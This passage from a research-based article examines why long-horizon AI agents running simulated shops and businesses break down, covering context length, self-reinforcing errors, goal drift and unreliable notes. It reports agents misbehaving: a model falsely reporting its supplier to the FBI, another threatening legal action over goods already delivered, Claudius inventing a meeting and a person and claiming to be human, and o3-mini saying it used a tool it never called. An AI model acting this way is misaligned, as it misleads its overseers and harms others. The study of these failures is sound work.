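In the 2026 interview with Latent Space, a host asked whether such breakdowns happen because the agent is near the end of its context window. Petersson had just explained that Vending-Bench used a sliding window, and both founders said its size was constant. Less than a minute later, Backlund made his remark about full context windows crashing the models and added that AI companies were not yet training models for long contexts.

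The remarks are compatible if Backlund meant windows that had reached the 30,000-token limit. Once a window fills up and stays full, the model gets a long input at every step, and the comparison of window sizes is also consistent with long inputs causing problems. But Backlund offered no new data. He was speaking from memory more than a year after the experiment, in reply to a co-host who had just said that earlier models had more trouble of this kind.

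The co-host also suggested that repetition, largely regardless of context length, might cause a breakdown when an agent tries to close its business but is still charged the daily fee thirty times. Researchers have since tested related ideas in controlled experiments.

### Does length alone do harm?

Backlund and Petersson argued against the long-input explanation partly on the grounds that the models could accept far more than the 30,000 tokens they received. Later research weakens this argument.

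Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*). With 30,000 tokens added, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24%. The two open models the researchers studied most closely also did worse when the filler was only blank space.

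Models did worse even when the software hid the filler from them, leaving only the distance between the facts and the question. Anthropic partly attributes context rot to the growing number of token pairs, but that cannot explain this result, because hidden filler adds no pairs for the model to consider. Du and colleagues connect the decline to earlier research on how training can leave models better at handling some positions in a text than others.

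They also tested three commercial models from the same families as those in Vending-Bench. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school maths problems and 1 point on general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths and lost 4 on general knowledge. A Claude model, called 3.7 Sonnet in the text and 3.5 in the results, lost 6 points on maths and 68 on general knowledge. That left it with less than 15% correct on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Inputs of 30,000 tokens could therefore have hurt the agents in Vending-Bench, but the size of the effect probably depended on the model and the task.

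### What the text contains

Errors in a long context can lower a model's accuracy, separately from the effect of length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. When they edited the record of a model's earlier answers so that every answer was correct, accuracy on the hundredth turn was still lower than at the start, which points to length as a cause. When they planted errors in the record instead, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they added more errors.

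Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected by the planted errors, but o3-mini was the only such model among the nine in Vending-Bench. The other eight could have become less likely to make a sensible decision when their context contained many of their own complaints about a missing delivery, regardless of how long the context was.

Other text can also interfere with a model's use of a fact that stays in its context window. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B, another small open model, process 400 records and number each answer one higher than the last. Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs, even though its previous answers were still in the context window and the prompt at step 100 was only 14% longer.

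In a follow-up, Serval added an exact reminder of the current count to each message. With the irrelevant text and no reminder, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs, but with the reminder it never did. The reminder also worked better than neutral text of the same length. In another test, Serval made one number in the record 10 too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs, but with reminders it returned to the true count within two steps.

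These results make it harder to tell why better notes help an agent. If a shop agent does better with an order list in every prompt, the list may be restoring orders that had dropped out of its context window, or it may be repeating orders that were still there, closer to where the model needs them. Serval's reminders came from software that had access to the right answer, whereas an agent's own notes can be wrong.

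### When shortening the context helps

Shortening the context helped the agents in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), as it should if long input is the main problem. Four open-weight models searched the web or a collection of documents for answers to difficult questions. They often gave up, or gave wrong answers with low confidence, long before filling their windows of 200,000 tokens or more. On one set of questions, 58% of attempts by the model GLM-4.7 ended this way. These endings became more common as the record of an attempt grew longer and as failed searches made up more of it.

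Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching lowered the share by less than half a percentage point. Vending-Bench sent agents a similar instruction whenever they stopped using tools. Summarising GLM-4.7's context each time it reached 32,000 tokens cut the share to 1% and raised accuracy from 34% to 49%. The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, and 42% of its attempts now ended with no answer. Xia and colleagues therefore describe context management as a way to get the agent to search for longer.

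*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite in tests of nine models, most of them small or several generations old. The tasks were artificial, such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Some agents saw their full history, while others saw only the recent part plus a record of the current state. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened history.

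Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the context. But shortening the history also removed information, so the comparison shows only that, in these tasks, this loss outweighed any benefit from shorter input. The contrast with web search makes sense, since an old page without the answer is mostly clutter, while every past transaction affects a balance. A shop agent deals with both kinds of text. It can forget last month's product searches but still needs its account numbers and unfinished orders.

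*EcoGym* by Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026) allows a closer comparison, using a simulation adapted from Vending-Bench. Its agents see only their latest 128 steps. When the researchers gave them additional memory in the vending task, Gemini 3 Flash's average net worth rose from about 5,700 to 10,100 with the most helpful type, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 11,300 to 18,900. Every type of memory they tried improved the results, which suggests that the agents had lacked information. As in Serval's experiment, though, the memory may have worked partly by repeating what was already in view.

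In *EcoGym*, longer context windows did not consistently improve results. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 128 steps and got worse as the window grew to 1,024, while Gemini 3 Flash did well at 1,024 after a dip at intermediate lengths. *EcoGym* varied the window only in a different task from Vending-Bench's, running an online content platform. That simulation reports the platform's current state after every action, so an agent needs old text less than one running a shop would.

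### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Changing the size of the context window is a poor test because it changes both the length of the input and the facts available to the agent. A better experiment would vary these separately, using the same model and simulation. All agents would see the latest 10,000 tokens of their history. Half would also get 50,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and half of each group would get a sheet of facts that had dropped out of the window, such as account numbers and open orders.

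The sheet should contain only what the agent has already read, in the original wording. If it said that the soda had not arrived, for example, it would correct the agent's judgement as well as its memory. The explanations then predict different results:

| Main cause of breakdowns | Effect of irrelevant text | Effect of the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | More breakdowns, with or without the sheet | Little change |
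| Lost information | Little change | Fewer breakdowns, at either length |
| Misjudging visible facts | Little change | Little change |

If irrelevant text harmed only agents without the sheet, that would resemble Serval's finding that the model no longer reliably used a fact that was still in its context. Researchers could use another group to test the effect of the agent's own errors by replacing its mistaken statements with correct ones of the same length, much as Sinha and colleagues did.

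Each comparison should start from copies of the same run, saved just before facts begin to drop out of the context, so that early luck does not determine the result. Researchers would also need about 40 independent runs per group, far more than five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in breakdowns from 50% of runs to 20%.

The day sales stop would no longer be a useful measure with current models. In *AutoVend*, five models from 2026 each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days in three separate runs, and all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. In 13 of them, however, profits grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, also found that agents may gradually stop acting. An experiment today would have to measure this gradual decline in growth or activity. Growth also depends on demand and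 on the stock an agent has built up, so every group would need the same simulated customers and the same starting point.

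## What went wrong in the runs that broke down?

Backlund and Petersson read the transcripts of failed Vending-Bench runs and found that agents usually got into trouble by misreading a delivery date, then reacted in different ways. At each step, the agent either already had the fact that would have helped or could easily have looked it up.

| Step | What the agent did | The fact it needed |
|---|---|---|
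| 1 | Took the expected delivery date to mean that the goods would be there that morning | In view, but misread |
| 2 | Told the sub-agent to restock the machine without checking the storeroom | Available through a tool, but not looked up |
| 3 | Took the sub-agent's error message as a sign of a serious problem | In view, but misread |
| 4 | Pursued the supposed problem instead of checking again later | Soon in the inbox and the storeroom, but not looked up |

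The agent arguably lacked one fact at the first step, because the goods could arrive at any hour of the expected day. But it had not yet received the second email, which announces that goods are in the storeroom. The error message at step 3 was also accurate. The sub-agent could not stock the cans because they were not there, as the agent should expect when a delivery is on its way.

### Four runs

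Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run followed this sequence. After the failed restock, the agent wrongly believed the business would fail after ten days without sales. The rule was ten days without paying the fee, and the agent had plenty of money to pay it. It searched for emergency contacts and then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation doesn't allow this, so it kept charging the $2 daily fee. Sonnet took this for theft and reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476. When the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead. It cited federal law and then the laws of physics in later replies, and its last reply was empty.

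The search for emergency contacts came at message 190. The history was then about 7,000 tokens long, based on the earlier estimate of 73 tokens for every two messages. Even a history three times as long would fit in the 30,000-token window, so Sonnet almost certainly still had the supplier's email in its context.

In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and looked for someone who could resolve it. Later, instead of calling the tool that moves the simulation to the next day, it wrote that it was doing so. The scaffold reminded it to use its tools, and it wrote almost the same sentence again. This continued for about 1,300 messages, half of them reminders, until the run ended. Each sentence included the tool's name, so o3-mini could still identify the tool. It may eventually have lost its examples of correct calls as the repeated sentences pushed older text out of the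 context window.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before the goods had arrived, and then accused its supplier of taking $272.50 and sending nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. After 77 days it demanded $30,926.50. By day 124, with the goods still in the storeroom, the claim had grown to $54,520.50 and Haiku was telling its sub-agent to prepare a "quantum nuclear legal intervention". Haiku's context window filled after 32 days on average, so by day 77 it had probably lost the records of the original order and the only storeroom check. Losing them cannot have caused the first mistake, but it may have made the mistake harder to correct.

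Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception because it recovered. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. It then began to describe itself as a character in a story, who listlessly checks the inbox when a new email arrives. At message 1,081 it correctly read the date on an email it had first seen some time earlier. The email was more recent than its failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods had since arrived. It asked the sub-agent to restock and made some sales.

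In a fifth case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money, though it could have checked the balance with a single tool call.

### How a breakdown sustains itself

The agents in these runs first went wrong by misreading an email. They may have stayed wrong for hundreds of messages partly because their own text crowded everything else out of the context window. Simulated time passes only with tool calls, so an agent that stops making them gets no sales reports or emails, only a reminder of about ten tokens after each reply. If its replies average 100 tokens, each exchange adds 110, and after about 270 exchanges a 30,000-token window contains nothing else. Sonnet's run continued for about 340 exchanges after what the model called its final response, although many of those replies may have been shorter than 100 tokens.

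The agent's earlier text may also act as an example for it to copy. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and after 200 refusals in a row the most likely continuation is another refusal. This could keep an agent stuck even when the supplier's email is still in its context window. Restoring the email would help an agent that has lost the facts, but one that is copying its own refusals may need a scaffold that removes them.

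Project Vend produced a similar loop without a failed delivery. In the second phase, Claudius got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff sometimes woke up to find the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated the business's supposed growth from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius replied with a list of "ultimate completion metrics".

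In an interview with Latent Space, Petersson suggested that after the agents have messaged each other for a few hours, "the context fills up with them rather than the external things". He thought the agents then converge on what their training made them, helpful assistants. This hypothesis would also explain why Cash started out strict about prices and then came to share Claudius's view that a customer deserved an exception. Each agent received new messages all night, but they came from the same model and contained few new facts.

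Anthropic eventually stopped Cash from rambling by using more aggressive prompting. If the prompt alone was responsible, a context window full of such messages does not always cause a loop. But Claudius also moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during the second phase, and the newer model may have been less prone to these exchanges.

### Do visible mistakes cause more mistakes?

Transcripts cannot show whether an agent's earlier text causes its later errors, because a hard situation could produce both. Researchers can test this by editing that text. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the running-total task and found that later errors increased, an effect they call self-conditioning.

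Very large open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also got worse as the share of planted errors in the record rose. With a correct record, they were almost perfect on the hundredth turn, so the length of the record was no longer a problem at that size. Reasoning models kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removed the models' old reasoning between turns, so they reasoned afresh each turn without referring to previous answers. Showing a non-reasoning model fewer past turns helped too, but this task requires only the latest total.

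Training on artificial mistakes seems to be a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to notice and fix them. The models often repeated their own mistakes even after noticing them. They were also worse at handling their own errors than the artificial ones. This may be why reinforcement learning works better, since it trains a model on its own attempts.

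A failed action can make the same action more likely, even with an error message right after it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models. Let *C* be the context before a tool call and *a* the call that fails. The change in the log-probability of making the same call again has two parts:

log *P*(*a* | *C* + call + error) − log *P*(*a* | *C*) = copying + meaning.

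Adding a failed call and its error to the context raised the probability of that call, among four possible actions, from 0.06 to 0.54. Copying, the effect of adding the call with a neutral acknowledgement, accounted for 83% of the increase. The rest came from meaning, the further effect of replacing that acknowledgement with an error. An instruction not to repeat the call did not solve the problem, but replacing the exact call with a description of what had failed removed 76% of the effect.

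These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the agents in Vending-Bench. But the pattern resembles o3-mini's loop, in which the scaffold kept adding reminders and left all the failed attempts in the context.

In Gumaan's tests, deleting the failed attempt and trying again produced more exact repeats than any other method, because it put the model back in the context that had led to the mistake. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested giving failing agents a fresh context, with 20 attempts in each condition. This changed how the agents failed but did not make them succeed more often.

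Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, is more optimistic about clearing the context. On a set of real software problems, agents solved 81.2% within three attempts, but would have solved 98.6% if the attempts had been independent. Yang's model fits this gap if a failed attempt left in the context makes errors 7.1 times as likely at each step. However, a gap would also appear if some problems were much harder than others. For example, an agent that always solves certain problems and never solves the rest gains nothing from a second attempt, whatever is in its context.

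A history of errors can even help when it includes the correction. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors from the same runs. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier error. The difference may simply reflect that some types of error are easier to fix. Still, an agent that once waited for a late delivery and then found it has a useful example in its context, unlike one that only complained about the delay.

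### Goal drift

An agent may also drift away from its goal without an obvious error. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund and four models that had also run Vending-Bench. In the hardest tests, the agent's overall goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for several trading quarters. It then had to notice that the fund had reached its target and switch back to minimising emissions.

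The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressures. If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without the pressures but only 60% with them, its drift score was 0.2. They scored separately whether the agent failed to sell the profitable stocks it already owned.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes failed to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. To test whether length caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell well below its original level.

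They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool use with random strings. The more strings the context contained, the more the agents drifted. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random strings cannot trade, so it counts as fully drifted. The test is therefore better evidence of copying than of a change of goal, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

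*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The models were told to maximise profit while messages urged them to care about emissions. All except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models resisted better, though the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Some tests also involved a change of goal, and in the longer of these only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

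A model's own history could have the same effect. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version with reasoning usually did.

Reasoning therefore protects models much less reliably here than in the running-total task, where each turn has one correct answer and requires little information from earlier turns. The setting also matters. When the agents had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered after taking over a drifting run.

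### How common is each cause?

Backlund and Petersson chose their excerpts because they were striking. They wrote that the failures usually began in the same way, but did not count how many did. Readers could easily overestimate how often agents fail through wild escalation, because an agent that reports to the FBI is more memorable than one that gradually orders less stock.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted mistakes more systematically, though in much shorter runs, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the agents' mistakes, and AI models sorted 6,967 of them by type. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45.1%, and planning errors 24.0%. But only 35% of the faulty actions were fresh mistakes rather than results of an earlier problem, compared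 with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors. o3-mini's typed-out tool calls may also have resulted from an earlier problem, its confusion about the delivery.

After a first mistake, the agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed it only about one time in seven. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues could not trace the failure to a single turning point.

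They also measured how often one wrong step follows another. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference must come from difficult tasks, where an agent is likely to make repeated mistakes whatever its context contains.

Even so, these rates are far too low to explain the longest breakdowns. If each wrong step led to another with probability *q*, a series of mistakes would last 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) steps on average, or 1.7 steps in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The chance of a series lasting 20 steps or more in computer use would be 0.581¹⁹, about 1 in 30,000. But o3-mini repeated its mistake some 650 times. Either the risk of another mistake grows as mistakes accumulate, or there are a few situations from which an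 agent almost never recovers.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still completed the task in 72% of those runs, because failing tests exposed the errors. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but completed the task only 19% of the time. Vending-Bench gave an agent in trouble even less help. Sonnet got no reply from the FBI, and the scaffold's reminder included no information about the delivery.

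*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful categories for understanding the role of memory. It distinguishes facts that dropped out of the context from facts that were still there but ignored. An AI judge sorted failures from a collection of more than 3,100 runs in four areas, including websites and databases. Both kinds of memory failure, together with false assumptions, made up 27.5% of the failures, so facts that had dropped out accounted for at most that share. The other 72.5% involved planning, misunderstood instructions, changes in the environment and accumulated errors.

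The researchers checked the judge against a person on only 40 runs, and they found that memory failures mattered more as tasks got longer, so their figure is a poor guide to an agent that works for weeks.

Keeping the full history in context does not prevent memory errors either. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed attempts at simulated physical tasks by GPT-5.4-mini, which had the full history in its context. In three of the four kinds of task, the most common error was acting against earlier evidence, for example by looking for an object in its old location. When objects moved, the difficulty was replacing old information with new.

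## Do agents read their notes, and can they trust them?

Notes let a shop agent keep a fact after it has left the context window, but only if the agent does four things. With the soda supplier's account number, the agent has to write the number down on day 3, look it up before reordering on day 60, and use the number it finds. It also has to correct the note if the supplier issues a new number in the meantime.

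Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it would quote the correct number after a change only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The failures also need different remedies, since extra storage doesn't help an agent that never opens its notes, and reading every note makes an agent worse off if some of them are false.

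### What agents wrote down in Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every simulated day but never retrieved the information. Each summary listed what had sold and what was in stock, and commented on whether the day had been good or bad.

Sonnet was nevertheless the most successful model in the test, and the summaries may have helped it anyway. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them improved its reasoning, as writing out intermediate steps before an answer often does for models. An agent's tool calls are also part of its history, so each summary stayed in the context window for about 51 days in an average run. Sonnet could compare this week's sales with last week's without opening the scratchpad. In its best run, it tracked its products' average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the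 human player never noticed.

Neither benefit would bring back an account number that had dropped out of the context window. Sonnet was also not tested without a scratchpad, so we can only guess how much its summaries helped. Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the scratchpad just as heavily but sold almost nothing.

The human player used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. These details are hard to reconstruct and rarely change, and a shopkeeper may not need them for weeks. But a stock level is out of date by the next morning, and the agent can get the current figure with a tool call. The human seems to have chosen better what to write down, although this was one person in one five-hour session.

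The GPT-4o mini agents with the smallest context windows used their memory tools no more than the others, although an agent with a small window needs notes more. This may be because a sliding window doesn't mark where text has been removed, so the agents had no sign that anything was missing.

### Notes that are always in view

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's whole scratchpad in every prompt, so the agent cannot forget to open its notes. Each prompt also includes the latest 20 turns of its history. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, starting with $200,000, and it accepts contracts from clients and assigns them to eight employees.

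About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent has to notice which clients' contracts keep failing and remember to avoid them.

Twelve models each played three times. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 ended with more than $1 million on average, while seven models finished with less than they started with. He et al. call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Based on their averages, the rank correlation between how often a model wrote notes and how much money it made is about 0.66, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Among the nine models below the top three, it is only about 0.33, which could easily be chance. The best models also inspected contracts more carefully before accepting them, so frequent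 note-taking may partly be a sign that a model is better at the job.

In about two-thirds of the runs, the agent never noted that it should avoid any of the bad clients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote good notes but did not follow them. On turn 7 of one run, it recorded a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline and a rule to take one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It also stopped updating its notes, which still listed its funds as $152,000 when the balance had fallen to −$3,000. Sonnet went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

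Another possible reason Sonnet broke its own rule is that it followed its prompt instead of its note. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicted the note.

Grok 4.20 correctly noted that its money would run out within a month, but with six days of money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts had always failed. Even Opus 4.6, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run, once took a contract from a client on its own blacklist.

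Better retrieval would not have helped in these cases, because the notes were in the prompt at every turn. Claudius similarly went back to offering discount codes within days of announcing it would stop, but its decision may no longer have been in its context.

### The meeting that never happened

A note can also be false from the start. Claudius sometimes invented important details, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Anthropic's account of Project Vend also describes a longer episode in which an invented event ended up in the agent's notes.

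On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, and then began to write as if it were human.

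The next morning, Claudius wrote that it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Eventually Claudius realised it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. Claudius gave this explanation to baffled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

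An invented claim in a conversation appears alongside the messages that contradict it and eventually leaves the context window, but one saved in a note can last indefinitely. Once the messages of 1 April had left the window, an agent reading the note would have found a record of a meeting and nothing nearby to cast doubt on it. The note would have looked like one about a real delivery, since the agent wrote both. Each time the agent read it, the claim would also have returned to the window, where the agent could copy it into new notes.

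Linking each note to the email or message behind it would make false notes easier to catch. The note about this meeting, for example, would have had no message to link to. The scaffold would have to add the links, because the agent could make up a reference just as it made up the meeting.

This false note coincided with Claudius's recovery, perhaps because its conclusion, that Claudius was not a person, was true. The story also gave Claudius a way to explain its earlier messages while accepting the employees' correction. If Claudius had instead invented a meeting at which security confirmed that it was human, the note might have prolonged the confusion.

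But the note may not have caused the recovery. Claudius had apparently already realised what day it was, and the meeting could have been part of the story it told afterwards. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, but it mentions that Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in its setup, such as being told that it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

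### When a true note goes out of date

A note that was accurate when written can mislead an agent later, even when the correction is right next to it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones. In one setup, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, an outdated version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement.

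Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered all 74 questions correctly without the outdated fact but only 33 with it. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 74 correct answers to 65. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated answer.

The effect could be weaker in a shop. The facts in this test were artificial, and the outdated answer often matched the real world. For example, one statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models may have given the outdated answer because they had learned it in training, but training doesn't favor an old account number over a new one.

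Outdated notes can make an agent do worse than it would with no notes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, express the condition as

*ξ* × *η* > *b*,

where *ξ* is the probability that the agent sees an outdated note, *η* is the probability that it follows the note, and *b* is the benefit it gets from notes that are still correct. Suppose one lookup in ten produces an outdated note next to the current one. A model that follows such notes as often as Qwen2.5-7B did would lose 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5 percentage points of accuracy. At Qwen3-14B's rate, it would lose about 1.2 points.

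Zhou and colleagues gave agents a series of 160 tasks that required choosing the right tool. In one phase of 40 tasks, the tool that had worked before no longer did. During that phase, an agent that kept all its old notes succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

Replacing old notes with new ones did not help, because the agent recorded only successes. It kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it had nothing new to record. A shop agent that records only successful orders could keep quoting a cancelled account number for the same reason.

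Zhou and colleagues' own system, TEPA, also learns from failures. For each note it counts the results that support it, *s*, and those that contradict it, *f*, and estimates the note's reliability as

*q* = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2).

TEPA moves a note to an archive if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be slow, because a note with 10 supporting results would need 25 contradictions to fall below the threshold (*q* = 11 ÷ 37 ≈ 0.297). TEPA therefore also archives a note when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which can happen after only a few failures. With TEPA, the agent succeeded in 95% of the tasks after the change, failing about twice in 40 attempts.

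In this test, a fixed program acted on whatever the memory returned. No language model was involved, so the result is weak evidence of how often a real model would follow an outdated note.

In a separate test, the language model DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about artificial facts like those in Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment. It got 58% right when the memory kept every version of a fact and 89% right with TEPA. Overwriting the old version also gave 89%, so a complicated system is unnecessary when new facts arrive as clear statements. On harder versions of the test, TEPA did worse than keeping every version. It scored 4% versus 8% on questions that combined several facts, and 0% versus 35% when the history was very long.

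### Changes that nobody announces

Overwriting an old note works only if the agent realises that new information affects it. If the soda supplier emails the agent that another company has bought it, the account number in the agent's notes may no longer work, even though the email does not mention account numbers.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested such changes in 400 scenarios involving a personal assistant. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. For each change, the researchers asked directly whether the old fact was still true. They also made one request that assumed it was, such as asking for a maintenance plan for a bike in daily use, and one ordinary request where the right response depended on whether it was, such as planning the week's commute.

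Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the models they tested, with 55% correct overall:

| Type of change | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information about the same thing, such as a lease in another city | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| New information about something related, such as a broken leg | 69% | 14% | 55% |

When asked directly, the model could often identify a fact as out of date, but it still went along with requests that assumed the fact was current. For example, a colleague might ask a shop's agent to put out the soda that arrived this morning when the cans are still on their way. The agent might try to restock even if it would have answered correctly when asked about the delivery.

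Memory systems did not solve the problem. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new information for 78% of the direct questions, but the model answered wrongly in 56% of those cases. When the request assumed the old fact, the model failed in 99%. The failures began when LightMem saved the new information. It found the old entry among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

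Chao and colleagues then built a system that checks which older notes a new message affects, including notes on related subjects, and marks them as outdated before anyone asks a question. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, from 9% to 68%. The improvement was smallest on ordinary requests, where the model scored only 32% and 43% on the two types of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on those requests with the full conversation and no memory system. The researchers designed their system for this kind of failure, so it may do less well elsewhere.

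### Where memory systems lose information

In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separately what memory systems lose when they save information and what they lose when they look it up. They collected records of agents doing tasks such as browsing the web, writing software and querying databases, and wrote 2,496 questions about what had happened. The same model, Qwen3-32B, answered all of them.

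The model scored 51.8% when it could read the full record, and between 12.3% and 46.1% when it used one of 15 existing memory systems. It scored higher than with the full record only when it used the researchers' own system, AMA-Agent, which gave 57.2%.

AMA-Agent uses a language model to go through the record one action at a time, noting what changed and linking each change to its cause. To answer a question, the system retrieves the five notes most similar to it and checks whether they are enough. If not, it follows the links or runs a keyword search. Its score fell to about 43% when the linked notes were removed, and to about 44% when the extra search tools were removed.

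In a simulated world of rooms and objects, Zhao and colleagues measured the losses at each stage for four of the existing systems. They first gave the model the original passages that contained the answer, then the system's saved version of those passages, and finally left the system to find the information itself:

| System | Original passages | Saved version | System searches for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
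| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

HippoRAG2 lost more when searching than when saving, while MemoryBank lost almost everything when saving, so a better search would help HippoRAG2 far more. But even when given exactly the right passages, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Using a stronger model also raised scores more than AMA-Agent did. GPT-5.2 scored 72.3% when it read the full record, about 20 percentage points more than Qwen3-32B, whereas AMA-Agent added about 5 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that memory design matters more than the model, partly because moving from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 32-billion one added only 3.8 points on average, but that comparison covers only two models from the same family.

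Asking agents questions about the past tests their memory only indirectly, so the researchers also had agents carry out tasks with six of these methods. In a text adventure game, agents succeeded 51.5% of the time with AMA-Agent, 47.5% with the full record, and between 27.5% and 37.5% with the other four methods. The differences were smaller on database tasks, where agents succeeded 26.2% of the time with AMA-Agent and 23.5% with the full record.

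### When notes help

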